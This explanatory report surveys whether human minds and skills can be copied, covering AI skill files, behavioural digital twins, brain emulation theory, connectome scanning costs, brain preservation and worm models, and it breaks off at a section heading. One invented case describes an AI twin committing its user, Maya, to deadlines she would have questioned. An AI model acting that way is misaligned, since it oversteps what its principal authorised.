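# Will Technologies for Copying Human Minds and Mental Skills Be Developed?

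## What would it mean to copy a mind or a mental skill?

Mind copying is a loose name for efforts to reproduce particular people's mental abilities on a computer. These efforts vary greatly in scale. Some software engineers write down how an experienced colleague reviews code so that an AI system can review it the same way. Other developers build programs that answer questions and draft messages as a specific person would. Researchers in a small scientific field hope eventually to scan a whole brain and run a working model of it on a computer, which is commonly known as mind uploading.

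A skill copy reproduces how a person or team does certain tasks, without imitating the rest of the person. A behavioural copy is a system built from a person's words, records or recordings to answer and act as that person would; vendors tend to call it a "digital twin" or an "AI clone". A whole brain emulation is a computer model that produces a brain's outputs by running the same internal processes as the brain. These are listed from easiest to hardest. A skill copy can ignore nearly everything about a person except the job, while an emulation has to include whatever matters to how the brain works, and nobody yet has a full list of what matters.

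This report uses several terms from neuroscience and AI. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own, mostly as brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Plasticity means the changes in synapses and wiring that let a brain learn and remember, so a brain model without it could not form new memories. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots run on such models. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools that let it do things like open files or run code.

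### Copying a skill

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes an open-source tool designed to preserve a teammate's years of working knowledge when they leave. A user gives it chat logs, design documents, code-review comments, emails and notes on past incidents. The tool writes two plain text files, one about how the person works (procedures, standards, rules of thumb) and one about how they communicate. An AI agent can load either or both as instructions. For a software engineer, the working file might direct the agent to check authentication, input validation and the exposure of sensitive data before minor issues. If a user objects that the engineer "would push back here", the tool records the correction and archives the old version. Zhou and colleagues treat the result as an editable document based on selected evidence,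 and do not claim that it is a faithful model of the person.

A skill copy succeeds if, on new work, it makes the choices that the person it copies would have made, but this is hard to test. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) distinguishes three things that a file about a named expert might give an agent: access to what the expert has published, a recognisable voice, and the expert's judgement. Kassis compiled files on four experts from their public work and loaded them into the same agent. With a file, the agent answered all 20 obscure questions about the experts' documented positions; without sources, it answered at most 10. But the questions came from the same material as the files, and a simple keyword search over that material answered 15 to 17. The voice was easy to recognise in short answers, though no easier than when the model wrote the expert's profile from memory.

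The experiment could not show whether the versions of the agent differed in judgement. All of them, including one with no file, scored between 94 and 100 per cent on 16 new scenarios, so the test was too easy to reveal a difference. Kassis suggests a better test, in which an expert agrees to take part and later cases are held back. The test would then compare what the expert and the agent choose, which cues each notices and when each decides to stop.

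Some evidence suggests that experts can add what a capable model lacks. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared three AI judges of source quality, one built with guidance from experts and two using rubrics that AI agents had written unaided. In this preliminary comparison, the judge with expert guidance agreed better with the experts' consensus, and its lead was especially large in spotting problematic sources. These experts gave guidance directly, whereas Kassis had only what experts had chosen to publish, so the two results are compatible if much of a skill is never written down. A fair trial also has to separate the value of distilling a skill from the value of having the records. The design in *KUPAS MASTER* (2026) does this by putting 177 questions, based on the work of 20 practitioners, to a bare model, a model that can search the raw records, and an agent with the distilled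 skills.

Watching an expert work does not fully solve the problem either. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) calls recovering a professional's method from observation "ill-posed", because many different methods fit any finite set of observed actions. An auditor who approves fifty accounts may be following any of several rules that give the same result for those fifty but different results for the next one.

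### Copying how a person behaves

A behavioural copy has no fixed list of tasks. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) defines its version as a computational representation of a specific person's mental states, dispositions or processes that operators keep up to date with data and use to predict, simulate or act as a proxy for that person. A film recommender falls outside this definition because it models little beyond a person's taste in films.

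Bonagiri and colleagues give two invented cases. Maya, a designer, uses a product that builds an AI version of her from emails, meeting transcripts, past decisions and samples of her voice. It drafts replies and attends minor meetings, but it also commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. Diego is a patient at a mental-health clinic. His therapists build a model of him from therapy transcripts, clinicians' notes and sleep data, and test possible treatments on it before trying them on him. Diego never uses the system himself. In both cases, Bonagiri and colleagues insist that the output represents a person and should not be taken for the person.

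How would anyone know that such a copy was good? Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, points out that resembling a particular person is a different achievement from seeming human. A chatbot with a made-up personality can seem human while resembling nobody. For resemblance, Brunet proposes a score. A judge sees transcripts from the original and from the copy and has to tell which is which. If *a* is the share of correct answers, the judge's advantage is |2*a* − 1|, and the copy's score is 1 minus that advantage. A judge who can only guess is right half the time, so the copy scores 1. A judge who is right three times out of four brings it down to 0.5, and one who is always right brings it to 0. (So does a judge who is always wrong, since that judge can evidently tell the two apart.)

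The score depends on who is judging and for how long. Ten messages with a stranger are a much weaker test than six months with a husband or wife. Brunet thinks that partial copies already exist in a limited sense, such as programs based on long interviews that reproduce a good part of a person's survey answers, and conjectures that copies will do worst over long periods with people who know the original well. The original also changes over long periods, so Brunet asks whether the copy's responses fall within the range of what the person might plausibly have done, rather than requiring it to follow the same path.

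### Simulation and emulation

Could a behavioural copy, given enough data, become a copy of the mind behind the behaviour? The usual reply relies on the distinction between simulation and emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that cause them, and an emulation as a model that matches the outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

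Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory, or report that there was none.

A simulation can, however, learn to decline a question when it lacks the information. In tests by Kassis, the agent attributed the wrong position to an expert in 1 to 4 out of 20 answers when it used profiles that a model had written from memory, but never when it used a sourced file. Such a system still cannot supply a memory that nobody wrote down, so it can only decline to answer.

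The distinction goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which also gives it a mathematical form. Let *x*(*t*) stand for the state of a system at time *t*, *I* for its input and *O* for its output. One rule, *f*, produces the next state, and another, *g*, produces the output:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

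A second system, with rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It is an emulation if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* once each state of one system is paired with a state of the other. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy could track its original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard that requires the copy's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that anything the copy does is something the original might have done.

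They also did this calculation for a much richer source than a diary. A lifetime's recording of what a person senses and does comes to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, each with its own strength, among 10²² possible connections. If the wiring had no pattern, listing which connections exist would take about 28 bits per synapse, in total more than ten times what the recording holds. Real wiring does have patterns, and a copy that only has to behave like someone needs less than the full state of the brain, so the calculation does not rule out a good behavioural copy. It does make it very doubtful that recordings of behaviour alone could yield an emulation. That hardly matters for many purposes, such as reviewing code to a certain standard, which doesn't require the reviewer's childhood memories.

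### Emulating a whole brain

An emulation needs data from inside the head. Zanichelli and colleagues describe three kinds of work: recording the activity of neurons in a living brain, mapping the brain's structure after death, which destroys the tissue, and building a computer model whose settings fit both sets of data. The running model needs a simulated or robotic body to provide sensory input and carry out its movements. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. They also grade models on seven features, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, plasticity, and neuromodulation, the action of chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A model that meets their minimum on these features counts as an emulation, but it could still be a poor copy of the brain, so its faithfulness has to be measured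 separately.

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a series of targets for a successful brain emulation, starting with an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan. Next comes a model that shows basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep, and then one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An emulation of an individual must behave more like that one brain than like any other and keep most of its memories and skills. The final targets are filling the person's social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person, but Sandberg and Bostrom set all three aside as poorly understood. It is odd to place the social role so high, because a behavioural copy might do a person's job, or fool their acquaintances, with no brain data at all.

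Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of copying a mind to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells one by one with artificial parts. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon scans a thin layer of brain, writes a program that models it, and compares the program's signals with those of the real tissue until they agree almost perfectly. The patient can press a button to let the program take over for a moment. If nothing feels different, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and moves on to the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. Moravec's patient can then think a thousand times faster, make duplicates and keep backups.

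In May 2007 the Oxford institute invited neuroscientists, microscopists and computer scientists to a two-day workshop on what copying a mind would require, which led to the 2008 report. The report's central question is how much detail a model must contain, and it lists eleven possible levels.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in the abstract, as in early AI programs |
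| 2 | Brain regions as modules, with the links between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Neurons that fire spikes, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | As level 4, plus ion channels, currents and voltages in the cell membrane |
| 6 | As level 5, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic products |
| 7 | As level 6, plus concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
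| 8 | As level 7, plus the way proteins join into complexes |
| 9 | As level 8, plus where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | As level 9, plus the positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Models further down the table need more computing power but less insight, because the behaviour of a membrane is easier to state than the function of a brain region. In an informal poll, most of the workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6, with a scan fine enough to resolve 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two hoped that a coarser model would be enough, and two thought that features from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. No experiment has since settled the question. Whole brain emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level the finer details no longer affect what happens above.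 They concede that emulation is not feasible if no such level exists.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, later denied that it had produced a roadmap. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation*, he complained that the report dealt almost entirely with gathering structural data and had no plan for system identification, the task of working out what an unknown component does. The objection is serious because Moravec's surgeon could check each program against living tissue, while a team scanning a dead brain has nothing to check against unless someone recorded that brain's activity while its owner was alive.

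### What "likely" depends on

Whether copying technology is likely to be developed depends on whether "developed" means a single demonstration or everyday use, and either could come first. Skill copies are already in circulation. By late May 2026, the public gallery for the tool that Zhou and colleagues built listed 215 skills from 165 contributors, but they warn that such counts measure distribution, not whether the copies work. With emulation, by contrast, there would probably be one expensive success long before anyone could buy one. The answer depends just as much on the date, since a person can consistently think a human brain emulation close to impossible by 2040 and rather probable by 2200.

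Any of these copies will come into wide use only if five conditions all hold: the copy is feasible, somebody wants it, somebody pays for it, the law and public opinion permit it, and nothing cheaper does the same job first. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. These figures are arbitrary, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each condition for it is likely. Treating the conditions as unrelated can make the estimate too low, because it counts the same doubt twice. Strong demand, for instance, brings in research money and can soften the rules.

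The conditions also apply differently to each kind of copy. The person or organization that wants a copy may not be the person it depicts. Diego's model, for example, serves his clinic. Emulation is particularly hard to fund. As Sandberg and Bostrom observed, mass markets pay for faster computers and research budgets pay for better microscopes, but hardly anyone else needs some of the remaining steps, such as handling and scanning very large volumes of brain tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Permission is already an open question for much simpler copies. Kassis admits that the experts in the mimeo files, most of them alive, did not approve the files and cannot correct or remove them.

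In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom named artificial intelligence as a technology that might overtake brain emulation. Artificial intelligence also competes with copies of mental skills. In Kassis's 16 new scenarios, the agent with no file on the expert already gave the recommended answer almost every time.

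## How would a human brain be scanned, and at what cost?

Brain emulation is the only kind of copying that needs the brain itself, and the first difficulty is that the scan must capture very fine detail. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that following these fibres and seeing the synapses they form requires a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives a slightly coarser figure of a few tens of nanometres. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, so a scan at 10 nanometres would contain about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels.

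To map a brain, a team has to preserve it, cut or swell it, image it, trace every neuron through the images, and correct the mistakes. Nobody has yet done this for a whole mammal brain. The finished maps are of much smaller animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the fruit fly. For mice and humans, the largest samples mapped in this detail are about one cubic millimetre each.

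### Preserving and cutting the brain

As the animal dies, technicians pump a fixative through its blood vessels to lock the tissue in place before it can decay. They then take out the brain, cut it into slabs and stain it, usually with heavy metals that make cell membranes stand out. Slabs about 1 millimetre thick have worked reliably so far, but larger brains are harder to cut smoothly, and a human brain is about 14 centimetres across.

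A fibre 1 millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. If even a few neighbouring slices tear or go missing, the fibre breaks in the data, and someone has to work out which loose ends belong together.

### Electron microscopy

An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes show far finer detail and have produced nearly all existing connectomes. In one method, a machine cuts the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and the microscope sends electrons through each one. In another, the microscope images the surface of a block, a diamond knife or a beam of ions removes a very thin layer, and the microscope images the fresh surface. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, so the detail is equally fine in all directions, but each layer is destroyed after one picture. Sections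 collected on a silicon wafer are thicker, but a team can image them again.

The fastest machines split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel, and can reach 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues put the sustained rate at 100 to 200 million voxels per second, after allowing for downtime and sample changes. One advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintenance over three to five years costs about the same amount.

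The main weakness of electron microscopy is chemistry. The images show the shape of a synapse but very little about which receptors it has, or which ion channels sit in the membrane nearby, and these help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. (Whether a model can do without that information is a question for the next section.)

### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy instead makes the tissue bigger. Technicians soak a thin section in chemicals that form a gel inside it. They then break down the structures that hold the tissue together and add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue's molecules apart evenly, so a light microscope can distinguish details that were previously too close together. Routine methods enlarge tissue 4 to 16 times in each direction, and recent ones reach 40 times or more. At 16 times, a whole human brain would fill about 5 cubic metres.

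Researchers using a method called LICONN expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged it with a standard light microscope at an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They then traced the neurons with software written for electron microscopy, about as accurately as the best electron-microscope projects. They could also label particular proteins in the same tissue, including one that marks gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopes tend to miss.

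But the method is slow. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Swelling can distort the tissue, and each further group of proteins requires another round of staining and imaging. Other laboratories have labelled about 20 proteins in one sample, but those samples were much smaller than a brain.

A third method uses X-rays, which pass through tissue several millimetres thick and so require fewer cuts. A consortium called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain this way and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, one machine would need just over two years. But the target resolution is 300 nanometres, enough to map cells and long fibres but not synapses. Laboratories have resolved single synapses with X-rays only in small frozen samples, and the work requires time at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that many other scientists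 want to use.

### Tracing the neurons and correcting the errors

Software first has to line the images up. For the fruit fly map that the Janelia Research Campus and Google announced in September 2026, researchers used a generative AI model to fill the small gaps where the tissue had been cut, so later programs could mostly ignore the seams. A second model then filled in the space inside each cell membrane and followed each neuron from one image to the next, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. For the worm's map, published in 1986, researchers traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers.

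Tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons into one. People have to find and fix these errors, and this proofreading is extremely slow in mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 40 hours to proofread the local branches of one mouse pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex and among the hardest to trace. That comes to $400 at $10 an hour.

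The largest mouse and human brain samples have been fully imaged, but people have checked few of the cells in them. The mouse sample, from a project called MICrONS, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses found by software. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the outgoing fibres of only about 1,700 of those neurons. The human sample, which surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation, contains about 16,000 cells, and its first release included 104 that people had checked.

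Google's PATHFINDER is an AI system that proposes many ways of assembling the fragments into neurons. A separate model uses a larger stretch of tissue to identify which assemblies have a plausible shape. The developers reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed in a 2025 preprint, a paper not yet peer-reviewed. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the test used unusually clean images, so the gain still needs to be confirmed on other datasets.

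E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organization, has a platform called PRISM that labels neurons with protein barcodes. Viruses deliver genes for 18 different proteins into the neurons, and each neuron makes a random mixture of the proteins, which serves as its barcode. Researchers expand the tissue, stain for the proteins in several rounds and read the barcodes. If a damaged patch interrupts a fibre, they can identify it on the other side by its matching barcode. In a sample of mouse hippocampus of about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with single-colour staining.

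Barcodes need not be unique to be useful. A code of 25 binary digits has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations, so in a brain of 80 billion neurons about 2,400 would share each one. But sharing mostly matters when a neuron has the same code as one it connects to. For a neuron with 3,000 partners, the chance of a match is about 3,000 in 34 million, or roughly 1 in 11,000. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly estimate that about 10 million neurons in a human brain would be affected, and position in the tissue could help resolve many of those cases.

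Getting the barcodes into the cells is much harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20 per cent of the cells in a brain. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. PRISM is therefore better suited to laboratory mice than to people. PATHFINDER avoids this limitation because it needs only the images.

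### The falling cost of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Both figures cover everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Neither comes from a mammal, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research, extends the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030. Multiplying each figure by the number of neurons in a larger brain gives a rough estimate of the cost of mapping it.

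| Cost per neuron | Status | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | Estimate for the worm map of 1986 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100 | Estimate for recent zebrafish work | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.40 | Implied by a $100 million mouse map; projected | $100 million | $120 billion |
| $1 | Trend extended to 2030; projected | $70 million | $86 billion |

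The table probably understates how hard it would be to scan a human brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 2,400 times the volume, so there is roughly twice as much tissue to image per neuron.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might last 17 years. Wellcome estimated that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with present technology, which works out to about three hours per neuron. That is far below the 40 hours for a pyramidal cell, but most of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where many are small.

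Maximilian Schons, who worked on the brain emulation report with Zanichelli, now thinks a mouse brain could be mapped for $100 million in about five years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he credits expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER. Almost all of the saving comes from proofreading. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If this means an hour of a human checker's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would need about 7.4 million hours, which at $10 an hour costs $74 million. That would fit within the $100 million but would leave little for imaging.

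The estimate is still a projection from very small samples. PRISM's demonstration covered about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and LICONN's about one five-hundred-thousandth. The two methods were not combined at scale. The researchers also have an interest in the field's growth. The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), discloses that Schons owns the company that coordinated the work and that another co-author, Philip Shiu, holds shares in Eon Systems, a brain emulation company. The estimate is still worth considering, but it is not a firm price.

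Current projects are more modest. Two American projects each aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about 2 per cent of the whole. One of them, a $33 million effort led by Harvard, seems to have been affected by changes in US government funding priorities in early 2025, though the technical work has apparently continued. Some MICrONS researchers are also working towards a complete mouse map. The New York Times (2025) reported that this would take decades or centuries with current methods, and that the scientists would have to find new techniques to finish within ten years. In Britain, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 award for mapping complete vertebrate brains, with the mouse as a later goal.

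The fruit fly map announced in September 2026 has not changed this picture much. It covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fly, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe for Google in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language news report, says the map includes more than 166,000 neurons and adds that a human map at the level of synapses remains far beyond present capacity. Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted a male fly reconstruction among the finished maps in 2025, so the announcement was more the publication of a large project than a sudden jump in capability.

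Many of the mouse "brain maps" that make headlines do not show synapses. Later in September, Swiss and American scientists published a map of the mouse motor cortex that 刘 (2026), in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成*, calls the most detailed yet. They used 547 tracing experiments to see where each small patch of cortex sends its signals, and found 16 subregions. The map is useful for studying diseases such as ALS, but it shows regions rather than how individual cells are wired together.

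### From a mouse to a human

The imaging time for a human brain follows from three figures: the size of the brain, the size of a voxel and the speed of the microscope. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres. A microscope that records 200 million voxels per second would need about 80 years, or 20 microscopes would need four. No one has carried out this four-year scan; it is a calculation by Zanichelli and colleagues. A human brain is 2,400 times larger:

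80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

A project would need 19,000 of the world's fastest electron microscopes, running day and night, to finish in ten years. If each sustained only 100 million voxels per second, the lower end of the range, the project would need twice as many.

Light microscopes could raise or lower the figure. At LICONN's demonstrated speed, one microscope images about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take almost 900,000 microscope-years. But LICONN used an ordinary laboratory instrument, and another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels per second, about 56 times LICONN's rate.

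| Method | Status | Mouse, microscope-years | Human, microscope-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | Speed achieved, whole brain not attempted | 80 | 190,000 |
| LICONN as demonstrated | Speed achieved on a tiny sample | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN tissue with optics as fast as ExA-SPIM | Hypothetical | 7 | 16,000 |

The last row assumes that ExA-SPIM's speed can be combined with a resolution fine enough to trace every neuron, which no existing instrument does. ExA-SPIM reaches its speed at a resolution of about 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth, which is much too coarse. Its developers are working on a new lens that, with greater tissue expansion, should improve the sideways resolution to 50 to 150 nanometres, still short of what is needed. If the combination did work, the microscopes would be fairly cheap. A set of 16,000 could image the brain in a year and would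 cost $3 billion to $4 billion, at $175,000 to $250,000 each. Three rounds of staining for different proteins might triple the imaging time.

The cost of electron microscopy for a human brain is much less certain than the time. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging budget for a mouse brain by 2,400 gives $480 billion to $720 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues quote running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 per hour, or $1.7 trillion to $8.3 trillion over 190,000 microscope-years. The lower range seems the better guide, because hourly charges at existing facilities probably include staff and idle time that a dedicated factory would spread over more imaging. Either way, a first human scan by electron microscope looks beyond any ordinary research budget.

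Proofreading would also be expensive. At PATHFINDER's reported speed, and on the same assumption about checkers' hours, a human brain would take about 18 billion hours to proofread, the work of nearly nine million people for a year. Even at $10 an hour, that would cost about $180 billion. Mapping a human brain therefore requires either another large improvement in automatic tracing, which is quite plausible given how fast AI has been improving, or barcodes that make most of the checking unnecessary.

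Compression could make storage a smaller obstacle. The raw images of one human brain would fill between 1 and 2.8 zettabytes, depending on the brain's size and whether each voxel takes one byte or two. Estimates put the world's entire digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Compression methods have shrunk electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the tracing, which would reduce the total to roughly 10 to 20 exabytes. The largest technology companies already handle data on that scale.

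### Why the scan destroys the brain

Every method that can resolve all the synapses in a brain requires the brain to be dead. Electron microscopes need slices or surface layers a few tens of nanometres thick, because the electrons cannot usefully penetrate further. Expansion microscopy breaks down the proteins that hold tissue together. X-ray imaging requires less cutting, but at this resolution the radiation damages even specially prepared samples.

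Scanning a living brain in enough detail may be possible, but no known method comes close, and the obstacles lie more in physics than in engineering. Light scatters in tissue, which limits sharp images of single cells to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reaches the whole brain but shows much less detail. bb.lv's *Биологи США установили, что мозг мыши практически неисчерпаем* (2025) describes a mouse brain atlas that Allan Johnson of Duke University and colleagues made from MRI scans with a resolution of 15 micrometres, millions of times finer than a hospital scanner. That is still about a thousand times too coarse in each direction, or a billion times by volume. A living human brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath, and surgeons who record from single neurons already have to correct for this motion.

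A destructive scan also allows only one attempt. If a team later learns that some molecule it didn't label affects how synapses work, it may have no tissue left to check. It would make sense to practise on many mice, and perhaps on monkeys, before scanning a human volunteer.

### Keeping a brain until it can be scanned

Since nobody can scan a human brain today, some people hope to store brains until somebody can. Freezing alone seriously damages the brain because ice crystals tear cells apart. Cryonics companies replace much of the body's water with antifreeze chemicals, but these tend to draw water out of the brain and shrink it, which makes the wiring hard to see.

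Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation deals with this by fixing the brain before cooling it. Researchers at 21st Century Medicine, a Californian company, published the method in 2015 after tests on rabbits and pigs. They pumped glutaraldehyde through the brain's blood vessels to bind its proteins in place. They then gradually added ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of car antifreeze, over several hours until it made up about 65 per cent of the solution. Next they cooled the brain to −135 °C, where it became a glass-like solid without forming ice. After they rewarmed the brain, electron microscope images from many parts of it showed clear synapses and traceable fibres.

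The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that had offered prizes for preserving a whole brain's wiring, gave the team its small mammal prize for a rabbit brain in 2016 and its large mammal prize for a pig brain in 2018. By then, one of the researchers had co-founded Nectome, a company that aimed to offer the procedure to people. The fixative has to flow through working blood vessels, so Nectome proposed to begin the procedure, which would kill the client, while a terminally ill client was under anaesthetic, under laws that allow assisted dying. After press reports in 2018, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its research link with the company.

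The rabbit and pig results are good evidence that fixation and cold storage can preserve the fine structure of a large brain. But the animals were healthy and under anaesthetic when the process began. If a person dies of a stroke, or dies hours before anyone can start, their blood vessels may be too blocked for the fixative to get through. The judges also examined only samples, and no one has traced the full wiring of a brain stored this way.

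A synapse can look perfect under an electron microscope after losing some of the molecules that set its strength, so good structure does not show that a memory could be recovered. Glutaraldehyde binds proteins so firmly that no known treatment could revive the brain. A client would therefore be relying entirely on a future scan and on someone knowing how to turn it into a working model.

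## Is a wiring map enough to make a working copy?

A connectome can't run as a model without rules for how each neuron responds to the signals it receives, and a scan supplies few of those rules. Fruit fly researchers have replaced the missing rules with simple assumptions and predicted some reflexes fairly well. But no published model built on a connectome comes close to doing everything its animal does, or to learning the way the animal does.

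### What has to be added

The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other, because the effect also depends on receptors, which electron microscopes barely show. It can even be unclear whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other. In flies, the chemical glutamate excites some neurons and inhibits others, depending on the receptor.

Neurons also differ in type. One may respond to a signal with a burst of spikes and another with a single spike, because they have different ion channels. If modellers know a neuron's type, they can measure a few cells of that type and apply the results to the rest. Measuring is slow because an experimenter has to hold a fine glass electrode against one living cell at a time.

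Some signals don't travel through synapses. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, and short protein fragments called neuropeptides, can drift to neurons that aren't directly connected to the neuron that released them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm *C. elegans* has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them. They also describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated single neurons with light and watched how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring.

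Finally, a model that is meant to learn needs plasticity rules, which state how each synapse changes with experience.

Recordings from living brains could supply much of this. But no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best results cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, usually too slowly to detect single spikes. Recordings alone may not be enough either, because many different settings of a model can fit the same recording. Experimenters can narrow down the settings by switching neurons on and off and measuring what changes.

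### The worm

Neuroscientists have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, and an ordinary home computer can run a model of them, but no one has yet built a complete working model.

OpenWorm, an open project launched in 2011, linked a worm's simulated nervous system to a simulated body and produced basic crawling. Its developers had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they had to use values from other animals. Signals passed from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the simulated worm couldn't react to its own movements.

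BAAIWorm, a virtual worm that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closed that loop. It senses an attractive chemical, moves towards it in a realistic zigzag, and senses the change as it moves. Each neuron has a lifelike shape and 14 types of ion channel, and the body has 96 muscles. Zhao and colleagues checked five of their model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones. A program adjusted the synapse strengths until the activity of the simulated neurons rose and fell together much as it does in real neurons. The network therefore matches recorded activity closely partly because it was fitted to do so.

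The model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and one main behaviour. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) therefore classes it as a model of a particular behaviour rather than a digital twin of the whole nervous system. A real worm also sleeps, searches for lost food, seeks a preferred temperature and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides.

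Another approach is to train a model on recordings of neural activity alone, without simulating the biology. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the neurons' activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated, from how quickly the errors shrank as they added data, that predictions nine times longer would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

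Zanichelli and colleagues attribute four decades without a complete model of the worm to missing data, not to wiring being of little use. Researchers could not activate the worm's neurons with light until 2005, and tracking individual neurons in a wriggling, transparent animal is still difficult. The worm is also a poor test of wiring in some ways, because most of its neurons use smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses. Even so, its history is a reason not to assume that a working model will soon follow a finished map.

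### How a simple neuron model works

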